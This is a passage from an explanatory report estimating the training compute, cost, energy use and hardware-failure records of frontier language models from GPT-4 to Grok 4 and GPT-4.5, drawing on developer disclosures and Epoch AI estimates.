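Published figures for GPT-4 span a factor of 20, mostly because they answer different questions:

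| Figure | Source | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| $40 million | Cottier and colleagues | How much hardware value and electricity did the final run use up? |
| about $60 million | *Report on Frontier Model Training* | What would renting the chips for the final run have cost? |
| $90 million | Cottier and colleagues | How much hardware value did the whole project use up, with experiments? |
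| more than $100 million | Altman | Unclear |
| about $500 million | *Report on Frontier Model Training* | How much money did a company need in order to build such a model? |
| $800 million | Cottier and colleagues | What did the cluster cost to buy? |

The rental figure of $60 million works out to a little over $1 per chip-hour, since 25,000 chips running for 95 days make 57 million chip-hours. *Report on Frontier Model Training* gives this figure but argues against using it, because rates that low require a commitment of several years, well beyond the end of the training run. The report compares these contracts to mortgages and favors counting the hardware purchase plus operating expenses while the company designs and trains the model.

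The $500 million figure in *Report on Frontier Model Training* draws on leaked projections of OpenAI's spending in 2022, which included $416 million for computing and data and $89 million for staff. It is more than a third lower than the $800 million that Cottier and colleagues give for the cluster alone. Most of the gap comes from the share of hardware cost assigned to the chips, since both use a price of about $15,000 for an A100. *Report on Frontier Model Training* assumes a share of 70 percent, which makes a cluster of 25,000 chips worth about $540 million, while the share in the study by Cottier and colleagues is only about half.

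Altman's remark best fits the cost of the whole project. Cottier and colleagues estimate that development took 2.2 times the compute of the final run, which brings the hardware cost to $90 million. Hardware made up at most 64 percent of development costs for the four models they examined, so the total for GPT-4 would be at least $140 million. But Altman may have meant only the final run at a higher hourly price, since 57 million chip-hours at $2 each would cost $114 million. His remark is therefore weak evidence against the $40 million estimate, though newspapers often treat his figure as the true cost.

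The final run's rental cost of $60 million is about 14 percent of what the leaked projections had OpenAI spending on computing and data that year, so most of the computing bill was for other work.

### Chips, servers, electricity and staff

The next table breaks down each model's cost. The GPT-4 breakdown covers the $40 million final run and uses the study's cost factors, while the Gemini Ultra breakdown covers the whole of development. Cottier and colleagues publish the staff share, and the other shares follow from the ranges they give.

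| Component | GPT-4, final run | Gemini Ultra, whole development |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 45% ($18 million) | 23% |
| Rest of the servers | 30% ($12 million) | 15% |
| Network between servers | 18% ($7 million) | 9% |
| Electricity | 7% ($3 million) | 4% |
| Research staff | not included | 49% |

The chips themselves made up less than half of the hardware and electricity cost of GPT-4's final run. They have to exchange results constantly during training, and fast connections between thousands of machines are expensive.

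Electricity is a small share of the training cost because the hardware is so expensive. During GPT-4's training, each A100, with its share of the servers and network, lost about 64 cents of value an hour. It drew about 0.6 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, which cost about 5 cents an hour at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. If electricity prices had doubled, the run would have cost 7 percent more.

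Getting enough power in one place is a separate problem. Cottier and colleagues estimate that Gemini Ultra's chips needed 35 megawatts of power capacity, the most of any model in their study. A company that can easily afford the electricity may still have to wait years for a grid connection of that size.

Staff costs are large partly because amortized cost covers the hardware only while it is in use, whereas researchers are paid from the first experiments to publication. Their pay is also high. Cottier and colleagues assume a median of $330,000 a year per person, including shares in the company. Staff costs make up 29 to 49 percent of the total for the four models, or 19 to 33 percent without the shares.

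Staff costs are the least certain numbers in the study. OpenAI credited 284 people on GPT-4, up from 25 on GPT-3, and Google credited 941 on Gemini, but nobody has published how much time each person spent. For GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues assume a median of 20 percent of a full-time job per contributor, with a plausible range of 5 to 80 percent. They consider Gemini Ultra's 49 percent staff share unusually high, because Google's long list of contributors raises the staff estimate while its cheap TPUs lower the hardware cost. In OpenAI's leaked projections for 2022, staff made up 16 percent of spending, though that figure covers the whole company and may not include pay in shares.

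### The end of disclosure

In April 2022, less than a year before GPT-4's release, Google published the details of its largest language model, PaLM. Drawing on these, SemiAnalysis' *The AI Brick Wall* reported that Google trained PaLM on 6,144 TPU v4 chips at 46.2 percent utilization. The Gemini report gives the chip type but not the number of chips or their utilization. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) also names the chip, the TPU v5p, and gives the size of a pod, 8,960 chips, but describes the number of pods only as "multiple".

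OpenAI said in 2023 that it would share more technical details with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against scientific openness. Patel and Wong thought OpenAI kept GPT-4's design secret because other companies could replicate it, and doubted that safety had much to do with the decision. They expected Google, Meta, Anthropic and several others to match GPT-4 soon.

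A few developers continued to publish their training compute. Inflection AI, a start-up, reported 10^25 FLOP for its Inflection-2 model in November 2023. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that it believed had used at least that much compute. It rated only nine of its estimates as high-precision, and none of those nine models came from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

Some later estimates also depend on the GPT-4 estimate, because other developers have compared their models with GPT-4. Inflection AI said that Inflection-2.5 used 40 percent of GPT-4's compute, and xAI said that Grok-2 used more than GPT-4. Epoch AI used both statements in its estimates, so an error in the leaked size of one cluster in 2022 could carry over to the estimates for models that other companies trained years later.

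## Llama 3.1 and Grok-2, 2024: runs on about 20,000 H100 chips

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July 2024, along with a paper containing most of the kinds of information that OpenAI and Google had withheld about their own largest models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the number of parameters (405 billion) and training tokens (15.6 trillion), the type and number of chips, the speed they achieved, and the causes of hundreds of breakdowns. This is the best-documented training run of its size, so it is a good test of the methods outsiders use to make estimates for other runs.

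Meta first set a compute budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost 50 times what it used for the largest Llama 2 model. To choose the model's size, it trained small models with between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP, found the best balance of parameters and tokens at each level, and extrapolated. The resulting scaling law gave an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. Meta settled on 405 billion parameters and somewhat less text, because at large budgets small deviations from the optimum barely affect performance. It chose a dense model, which uses every parameter for every token, over a mixture of experts, which it considered harder to train stably.

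### Counting the run both ways

For a dense model, the parameter formula needs no guess about active parameters:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP

The hardware count needs chip-hours, which Meta published in its model card. Mozilla's *Meta Llama 3.1 405B* page reproduces the card, which lists 30.84 million H100-hours. Meta used up to 16,384 H100s, so this equals 78 days on the full set. In the main stage of training each chip achieved about 400 teraFLOP/s, a utilization of 41 percent:

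30.84 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 400 × 10^12 FLOP/s = 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

This is 17 percent more than the first count, but it assumes that the chips were training during every hour listed on the model card. Meta reports that useful training took up more than 90 percent of the elapsed time. At exactly 90 percent, the hardware count falls to 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP, about 5 percent above the first count.

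Some of the remaining gap probably arises because the first formula leaves out the comparisons between tokens. NVIDIA's benchmark for the same model uses 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP per 8,192-token sequence, 9 percent more than the formula gives. At that rate the run took 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta also trained on about 800 billion tokens in a later stage that extended the context to 128,000 tokens. If the 15.6 trillion tokens don't include these, they added at least 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The usual figure of 3.8 × 10^25 is therefore slightly low, but well within the 30 percent error that the European Commission allows.

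Utilization averaged about 35 percent over all the chip-hours on the card, which include time lost to failures and restarts. A figure like this is the better one for an outsider who knows only the number of chips and the length of a run, since the 41 percent applies only while training is going well. Microsoft's *Meta-Llama-3.1-70B* page shows the same table, with a total of 39.3 million hours for three models of different sizes. Dividing the large model's FLOP by that total gives an incorrect utilization of 27 percent, because the total includes the hours spent on the other two models.

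### What it cost

At $2 per chip-hour, renting the chips for the run would cost $62 million. At the $1.50 to $3.00 that Denain and Wu use for pre-training, it would cost $46 million to $93 million. Meta owned its chips, so amortized cost is the better measure, and Epoch AI estimates that at $50 million in 2023 dollars.

At $31,000 per chip, including servers and networking, the 16,384 chips Meta used would have cost about $510 million to buy. The full cluster of 24,576 would have cost about $760 million. At Cottier and colleagues' rate of depreciation, new hardware loses 6.7 percent of its value over 78 days of use, or $34 million for the 16,384 chips. At $40,000 per chip, closer to SemiAnalysis's earlier estimate, the loss is $44 million, and adding electricity brings the total near Epoch AI's figure.

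The electricity was cheap. At the 700 watts the model card lists for each chip, the chips used 21.6 gigawatt-hours during the run, which would cost $1.7 million at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. Cooling and the rest of the servers would add to that.

### 466 interruptions in 54 days

Meta recorded 466 interruptions during 54 days of pre-training, an average of one every 2.8 hours. Forty-seven were planned, mostly for firmware updates and changes to the configuration or data. The other 419 were unexpected, and Meta attributed about 78 percent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults.

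One broken chip can stop all the others because training is synchronous. Each chip handles part of the model and the text, and at every step the chips must exchange results before any can continue. After a failure, software removes the faulty server and restarts the whole job from the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), so the work done since then is lost.

The individual chips were fairly reliable. With about 16,000 of them running, 419 failures in 54 days is one for every 50,000 chip-hours, or nearly six years of continuous work by a single chip. The interruptions were also short, with an average loss of less than 17 minutes each if at least 90 percent of the time was useful. At $2 per chip-hour, losing 10 percent of the time over the whole run would cost about $6 million.

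Meta limited the lost time by starting jobs faster, spending less time on checkpoints and automating most repairs. Its staff had to intervene significantly only three times in the 54 days. Finding the fault was often the hard part, because a broken connection between chips can stall a job without producing an error message. Meta's software logged every exchange between chips so engineers could see where the job had stopped.

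Other problems slowed the run without stopping it. A single slow chip could hold up thousands of others. Throughput varied by 1 to 2 percent over the day because the chips slowed in the midday heat. When all the chips paused or resumed at once, the data centre's power draw swung by tens of megawatts, which strained the grid.

Meta has since published a second record, from a job on about 32,000 chips. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, compared with 3.8 unexpected ones in the Llama 3.1 run. Useful training time rose to between 95 and 97 percent. The causes changed as well:

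| Cause of unexpected interruptions | Llama 3.1 405B, 16,384 chips | Later job, about 32,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 35.3% | 7.4% |
| GPU's high-bandwidth memory | 17.2% | 22.9% |
| Software bug | 12.9% | 7.1% |
| Network switch or cable | 8.4% | 5.3% |
| Host maintenance | 7.6% | 6.2% |
| Communication timeout | 1.7% | 9.0% |
| Silent data corruption | 1.4% | 5.5% (with other numerical errors) |
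| Devices on the servers' internal PCIe connections | negligible | 18.0% |
| Other | 15.5% | 18.7% |

The Llama paper lists faulty GPUs as the cause of 30.1 percent of the failures, but its own count of 148 out of 419 is 35.3 percent. The same error affects its figure for GPU problems of all kinds, which it gives as 58.7 percent but should be 64 percent according to the counts.

Salpekar and colleagues credit the fall in GPU faults to fixing specific failures and quickly removing faulty chips. Memory is now the leading cause of these faults. *Leto* (2026) cites a production study in which H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per chip as A100s, possibly because they have more memory. Many failures do not require a repair. Across 19 large jobs at ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 percent of failures.

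Silent data corruption, in which a chip returns a wrong result without reporting an error, is rarer but takes longer to trace. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) notes that heavy training loads can expose defects that factory tests miss. In Meta's later job, just seven servers caused 37 interruptions through numerical errors, and finding the cause took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion jumped to enormous values.

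Larger clusters fail more often and take longer to restart. At 100,000 chips, Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes and a recovery time of 10 minutes, which leaves only 44 percent of the time for training. To reduce this loss, they divide the cluster into groups of several thousand chips, each with its own copy of the model. When a chip fails, only its group restarts while the others keep training. In tests on 98,000 chips, this cut the stall to 3 minutes and raised the share of time spent training to 80 percent.

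The 44 percent figure may be too low for other clusters. A failure every 18 minutes is nearly three times the failure rate per server in the 32,000-chip job. At that job's rate, a 100,000-chip cluster would have a failure about every 50 minutes, and even the old method would leave about 80 percent of the time for training.

### Grok-2

Much less is public about Grok-2, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in August 2024. In an April 2024 interview reported by Data Center Dynamics, Musk said that training the model took about 20,000 H100s. The Decoder (2024) reported that xAI had leased 24,000 H100s from the cloud company Oracle, which is compatible with Musk's figure if some of those chips were used for other work.

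Epoch AI estimates that training Grok-2 took 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP, based on xAI's published material, Musk's statements, and what it knows of the hardware and training time. At 40 percent utilization, 20,000 H100s would need 44 days to do this. The run would use 21 million chip-hours, which would cost $42 million at $2 per chip-hour. Epoch AI estimates the amortized cost at $30 million.

Epoch AI rates its estimates for Llama 3.1 and Grok-2 as high-precision, but the one for Llama 3.1 deserves more confidence. Meta published the inputs to both formulas, so anyone can check one count against the other. For Grok-2, the number of chips is a round figure given in an interview before training had finished.

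### Why faster chips brought so little extra compute

By the central estimates, Llama 3.1 405B took 1.8 times as much compute to train as GPT-4, and Grok-2 took 1.4 times as much. Yet OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 on A100s, and an H100 is 3.2 times as fast as an A100 at 16-bit precision.

| | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 405B | Grok-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 25,000 A100s | 16,384 H100s | about 20,000 H100s |
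| Peak speed of all chips | 7.8 × 10^18 FLOP/s | 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP/s | 2.0 × 10^19 FLOP/s |
| Length of run | 90 to 100 days | 78 days (from chip-hours) | 44 days (at 40% utilization) |
| Training compute | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Amortized cost | $40 million | $50 million | $30 million |

Meta used a third fewer chips than OpenAI, so its peak speed was only 2.1 times as high. It also trained for about 18 percent less time, at about the same average utilization, so its total computation was 1.8 times as large. The H100's faster 8-bit arithmetic could have raised the total further, but Meta trained at 16-bit precision.

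Musk said in the April interview that a shortage of advanced chips was hampering Grok-2's training, according to HeraldLIVE (2024). Meta was less constrained. If it had used all 24,576 chips in the cluster for 95 days at the same efficiency, it would have reached 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP, more than three times GPT-4's total. But it also used the hardware for other work, including 8.5 million chip-hours for the two smaller Llama 3.1 models.

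Developers also had less need for a much larger run, because better data and methods were improving the performance they could get from a given amount of compute. Meta reported in its paper that Llama 3.1 405B scored 87.3 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 85.1 percent for a version of GPT-4 from January 2024. Matching GPT-4 was enough to give Meta one of the best models available.

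The factor of 1.8 depends on the leaked details of GPT-4's training. The Llama run would have been smaller than GPT-4's if GPT-4 used 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, the top of Epoch AI's interval, and 4.6 times as large if GPT-4 was at the bottom.

### Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet: tens of millions of dollars

Anthropic's leading models at the time seem to have used a similar amount of training compute. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay of 29 January 2025, that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's to train". He called it a mid-sized model, said it was trained 9 to 12 months earlier, and denied rumours that its training had involved a larger or more expensive model. He also said it outscored the original GPT-4 on almost all benchmarks and cost users about a tenth as much.

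A month later, Anthropic gave a similar figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Ethan Mollick, who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, had described the model as part of a new generation trained with over 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic contacted him to say that the model was not part of that generation, that it had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that future models would be much bigger.

These statements give only a rough idea of training compute. If "a few tens of millions" means $20 million to $50 million, and Anthropic paid the equivalent of $2 per H100-hour at 40 percent utilization, the total would be 1.4 to 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates 3.6 × 10^25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, based on benchmark scores, and 3.4 × 10^25 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, based on Anthropic's statement, both at the upper end of that range. Its range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26. Neither statement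 specifies whether the cost includes experiments or how Anthropic priced the chips.

### DeepSeek-V3 and the $5.6 million figure

Amodei disclosed the cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in response to a much lower figure for DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put the cost of training at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 each. The chips were H800s, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower connections.

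| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the context | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The chip-hours are plausible. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

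6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Each chip had to average 343 teraFLOP/s, or 35 percent of the H100's 16-bit peak, to perform that much computation in 2.664 million chip-hours. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025), using its own scaling model, predicts 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. Outsiders can verify the size of DeepSeek's model because the company released it, but they have to trust the company on the number of training tokens.

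At the same $2 per chip-hour, Llama 3.1 405B cost 11 times as much to train as DeepSeek's model. Nearly all of the difference comes from the number of parameters used for each token, which was 405 billion for Llama and 37 billion for DeepSeek. The average speed per chip was almost identical in the two runs, although DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic at 8-bit precision, which is faster. That gain was presumably offset by slower connections and by the extra traffic between chips that a mixture of experts creates.

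According to DeepSeek's report, the figure excludes earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. It covers only the rental cost of one run, so it also leaves out salaries and the price of the cluster. The 2,048 H800s, with servers and networking, would have cost about $64 million if they were priced the same as H100s. DeepSeek-V3 also learned from the outputs of one of the company's R1 reasoning models during post-training, and the table does not include the cost of training that model.

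The $5.6 million figure attracted little public attention until January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3. Nvidia's share price fell by about 17 percent, and commentators compared the cost of one run with the billions that American companies were spending in total. The figure also excludes the reinforcement learning that turned DeepSeek-V3 into R1, though many took it for the cost of R1. Data Center Dynamics pointed out that DeepSeek had not rented its servers and had made more than one training run. Bank of America called the claim "misleading" for leaving out research and experiments, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. That criticism applies more to the news coverage than to DeepSeek's report, which states the exclusion in the same paragraph as the cost.

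Amodei cited reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, worth about $1 billion, though he could not confirm them. He argued from those reports that DeepSeek's total spending was "not vastly different" from that of American AI companies. He accepted the $5.6 million figure for the run itself. He thought DeepSeek had roughly matched American models 7 to 10 months older, at a cost in line with the usual yearly fall. Amodei was not a neutral source, since he runs a competitor and was arguing for tighter limits on chip sales to China. But his disclosure about the cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet allows a fairer comparison than the headlines made. If that model cost $20 million to $50 million, DeepSeek-V3's final run was about 4 to 9 times cheaper.

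## Grok 3 and Grok 4, 2025: runs on 100,000 chips and more

xAI trained Grok-2 on leased chips. For its next models it built its own cluster, Colossus, in Memphis, Tennessee. The first 100,000 chips, all H100s, came online in September 2024. Sacra's *xAI's Colossus GPU Advantage* gives the building time as 122 days, plus another 92 days to double the cluster to 200,000.

It is less clear when the second half was ready to use. xAI's February launch announcement, *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), already mentions a 200,000-chip cluster, but SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that, by xAI's account, the number of chips passed 200,000 only in May. SemiAnalysis later estimated that the site had roughly 200,000 H100s and H200s (an H200 is an H100 with more memory), about 30,000 newer GB200s, and a power capacity of about 300 megawatts. That capacity is more than eight times what Gemini Ultra's chips needed.

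Most of the power for training Grok 4 appears to have come from mobile gas turbines, according to Epoch AI. The turbines presumably helped xAI build quickly, without waiting for a grid connection. By March 2025, the hardware had cost about $7 billion, or $35,000 for each of 200,000 chips.

### Grok 3: the first run above 10^26 FLOP

xAI launched Grok 3 on 17 February 2025 without giving a FLOP figure, but it offered two clues. The first was a number of chip-hours. Neowin's *Elon Musk's xAI unveils Grok 3 reasoning model* reports 200 million on more than 100,000 H100s, which is about 83 days on 100,000 chips. At 40 percent utilization,

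200 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 0.4 × 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s = 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP

The second clue was a comparison with Grok-2. Musk had said that Grok-3's pre-training took 10 times as much compute as Grok-2's, according to Tom's Hardware, and xAI researchers said 10 to 15 times at the launch, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI unveils Grok-3 with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2025). Multiplying Grok-2's 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP by 10 to 15 gives 3.0 to 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok-3.

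Epoch AI estimates that training took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP and rates the figure high-precision. This is slightly above the range from the second clue and well above the result from the first. Reaching it in 200 million chip-hours would have required the H100s to run at 65 percent of their 16-bit peak, when 30 to 50 percent is typical. At the average speed Meta's chips achieved for Llama 3.1 405B, the same chip-hours would have produced only 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The estimate is more plausible if xAI did much of the arithmetic at 8-bit precision, where the same total needs only 32 percent of the peak.

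Grok 3 was the first model in Epoch AI's data trained with more than 10^26 FLOP (*How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*, 2025). Both estimates of its training compute, 2.8 × 10^26 and 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, are above that threshold. If the chip-hour figure is right, the run exceeded 10^26 FLOP at any utilization above 14 percent. At $2 per chip-hour, renting the chips would have cost $400 million, more than six times the equivalent figure for Llama 3.1 405B.

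### Grok 4: as much reinforcement learning as pre-training

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. *Grok 4* (2025) says the company used all of Colossus for reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale", with more than ten times the compute of earlier work. xAI had previously used mostly mathematics and coding problems, and for Grok 4 it collected problems with checkable answers from many more fields.

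Sources disagree about what increased tenfold from Grok 3 to Grok 4. The Information reports that it was reinforcement learning alone. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* applies the figure to the whole of training, and so did Musk, whom R&D World quotes as saying "It's 100 times more training than Grok 2". That factor of 100 can't describe total FLOP in any ordinary sense, because it would imply 3 × 10^27 FLOP. At 40 percent of their 16-bit peak, 200,000 H100s would need more than 14 months for that, and the first chips in Colossus had been running for only ten. 8-bit arithmetic could have halved the time, but xAI did not have the second 100,000 chips for much of those ten months.

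Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Its cost estimate assumes 246 million H100-hours, a figure based on what it knows of Grok 3's training and an assumption about how much xAI scaled it up. Renting the chips at $1.90 to $2.20 an hour would cost $490 million, and adding depreciation to the cost of power gives the same total. Both calculations use the same 246 million hours, so their agreement doesn't confirm that figure. Epoch AI warns that the hours are very uncertain and that xAI's statements are often vague.

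The energy estimate, 310 gigawatt-hours, uses the same starting point. Epoch AI multiplies the chip-hours by each chip's 700-watt maximum draw, roughly doubles the result to account for other equipment in the servers and network, adds a fifth for cooling and power conversion, and assumes that the chips draw three-quarters of their maximum on average. Spread over 200,000 chips, the run would take 51 days and draw about 250 megawatts, within the capacity of a 300-megawatt site. At 8 to 20 cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost $25 million to $62 million.

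Estimates of the run's emissions differ by about a factor of two. Epoch AI calculates 154,000 tons of carbon dioxide, while Stanford's figure is 72,816 tons, according to AlgeriaTech's *The Stanford Number That Reframes the AI Debate*.

### What counts as training compute

Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). An estimate that ignored post-training therefore missed only about 1 percent of the total compute. If xAI really used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, an estimate that left out reinforcement learning would miss half of the total.

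"As much" could refer to FLOP or to chip-hours, and the two measures give very different results. During reinforcement learning, a model writes long answers one token at a time. The chips must fetch the model's parameters from memory again for each token, so their arithmetic units are idle much of the time. Denain and Wu assume utilization of 5 to 20 percent for this stage in their main text and 1 to 10 percent in the appendix, compared with 15 to 35 percent for pre-training.

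If xAI spent 200 million chip-hours on reinforcement learning, the same number as it reported for Grok 3, at 10 percent utilization, it would add only 7 × 10^25 FLOP. The same hours of pre-training at 40 percent utilization would yield four times as much. Matching the pre-training FLOP at 10 percent would take 800 million chip-hours, or 167 days on all 200,000 chips. The two launches were less than five months apart, so equal chip-hours is the more likely meaning.

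On that reading, $490 million could also be too low. If xAI built Grok 4 on the pre-trained model behind Grok 3 and then used as many chip-hours again for reinforcement learning, the total would be 400 million chip-hours, or $800 million at $2 each. The FLOP estimate would hardly change, because the added hours would contribute only 7 × 10^25 operations. Adding those to Epoch AI's figure for Grok 3 gives 5.3 × 10^26, close to its estimate for Grok 4.

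xAI has not said plainly whether the two models share their pre-training, though its announcement credits the improvement to reinforcement learning and not to a larger pre-training run. The answer affects how to read the record. Epoch AI's handbook includes the compute of a pre-trained base model in the total for any model built on it. If Grok 4 had the same base as Grok 3, most of its 5 × 10^26 FLOP would be operations that Epoch AI had already counted for Grok 3, and adding the two totals would count them twice.

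Checking the estimate with the parameter formula is no easier, because outsiders do not know how many active parameters Grok 4 has, how many tokens it was trained on or how much text it generated during reinforcement learning.

Developers have no common standard for reporting such runs. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) identifies only one earlier set of public guidelines, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The paper's first principle is to count all the compute and money a project uses, including the failed experiments that the European Commission leaves out.

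Even an exact count of training compute would be harder to interpret than before. Epoch AI thinks that in current frontier models, extra compute for reasoning training probably improves performance more than the same amount of extra pre-training. If so, two models trained with the same total compute can differ in ability because their developers divided it differently between the two kinds of training.

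### A $490 million run on a $7 billion cluster

Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of training Grok 4 is 7 percent of the price of Colossus, the cluster it was trained on. Both figures are legitimate measures of cost. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* measures investment in a training run by the purchase price of the cluster, which makes Grok 4 a $7 billion project.

Charging the run only for the weeks it used the chips leaves $6.5 billion of the hardware's cost uncovered. xAI has already paid this money and has to earn it back from the chips' other uses, such as later training runs, experiments and answering users' questions. At rental prices, Grok 3 and Grok 4 together account for about $900 million, or 13 percent of the hardware's cost. Subscribers and business customers may eventually cover the rest. If they don't, or if newer chips make the H100s obsolete sooner than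 expected, xAI and its investors will bear the loss.

The depreciation rate determines how much of this risk appears in the price of a single run. At the rate Cottier and colleagues use, a $7 billion cluster loses about $310 million of its value in 51 days. With electricity included, training Grok 4 would have cost $335 million to $370 million, about a quarter to a third less than Epoch AI's estimate.

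A developer that rents chips passes some of the risk to their owner. Oracle owned the cluster that xAI leased for Grok-2 and could lease it to another customer afterwards, although a long contract would have left xAI paying for chips it no longer needed. According to SemiAnalysis, large cloud companies were willing to finance and build even bigger sites for xAI's rivals. xAI built Colossus itself, which gave it control over the schedule but meant it had to pay the full cost.

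### Test scores against smaller runs

In its February announcement, xAI compared Grok 3, with its reasoning mode turned off, to four rivals. xAI chose the tests, so they may favour its model. The top row of the table gives training compute. These figures are Epoch AI's estimates, except the one for DeepSeek-V3, which is calculated with the parameter formula.

| | Grok 3 | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 |
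|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 4.6 × 10^26 | no estimate | 3.6 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 75.4% | 64.7% | 65.0% | 53.6% | 59.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 57.0% | 36.0% | 40.2% | 32.3% | 33.1% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 79.9% | 79.1% | 78.0% | 72.6% | 75.9% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 43.6% | 44.3% | 28.4% | 38.2% | 24.9% |

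Grok 3 had a clear lead in science and programming. In general knowledge it was less than two points ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, despite using about 13 times as much compute, and Gemini 2.0 narrowly beat it on factual questions. An early version took first place on Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between anonymous answers. *Grok 3 Scales Up* says the results suggest that more training compute was still a viable way to build better models.

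The table can't isolate the effect of compute. Epoch AI inferred the compute totals for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o from benchmark scores, so those two comparisons are partly circular. The comparison with DeepSeek-V3 is more reliable because that model's size is public. Grok 3 used about 140 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3 and scored 16 points higher in science, 24 in programming and 4 in general knowledge. xAI also had newer methods than Anthropic had when it trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet in early 2024.

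At its release, Grok 4 had a wider lead on some tests. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, xAI reported a score of 15.9 percent, against about 8.6 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. In Vending-Bench, a simulation of running a vending-machine business, Grok 4 finished with an average of $4,694 and Claude Opus 4 with $2,077. Epoch AI estimates that training Claude Opus 4 took 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, less than a third of Grok 4's total, but this estimate is speculative, with a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26.

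Some of the most widely quoted scores come from a different product, Grok 4 Heavy, which follows several lines of reasoning in parallel before it answers. It scored 50.7 percent on the text-only questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems. Both training and the compute used during inference contributed to that result.

xAI's lead was also short. Grok 4's extra compute gave xAI strong results in July 2025, but within a month, in August, OpenAI released GPT-5, which Epoch AI called a new state of the art. GPT-5 was probably a smaller run than Grok 4, since Epoch thought it had very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5 and expected GPT-4.5 to have cost slightly less than Grok 4.

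### Still the largest known run

In September 2026, fourteen months after the model's release, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4's training run as the largest known. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database. In July 2026, the record was still roughly $400 million in 2023 dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4.

The record covers only known training runs. Companies have released many stronger models since, and some may have taken more compute, but their developers have not published enough for a comparable estimate. Companies may also have made fewer attempts to break the record. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says very large runs are scarce partly because companies need time to build the data centres for them.

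## GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, 2025: a smaller final run inside a larger budget

On 27 February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model up to then. GPT-5, released in August, outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks but probably took less compute to train. Each earlier GPT generation had taken more compute than the one before. OpenAI's total spending on research compute still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

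### Training across several clusters

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) says that the company trained the model on Microsoft's Azure supercomputers, but not how many chips it used or for how long. In a recorded discussion of the run, quoted by Lockwood, who writes about supercomputers, OpenAI staff said they treat each whole GPT number as a hundredfold increase in compute and were aiming for a tenfold increase with GPT-4.5. Amin Tootoonchian, the company's chief system architect, said no single cluster had enough chips for that, so OpenAI spread the run over several.

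Splitting a run is hard because connections between clusters are slower than those inside one. Training started far slower than planned, and one speaker recalled that it was at first projected to take something like two years. The estimate fell as engineers fixed faults during the run. One fault crashed the job only once in every hundred or thousand steps, rarely enough that the team could have ignored it. Tootoonchian said the old software had been at the edge of what it could handle, and named fault tolerance as the main requirement for another tenfold increase.

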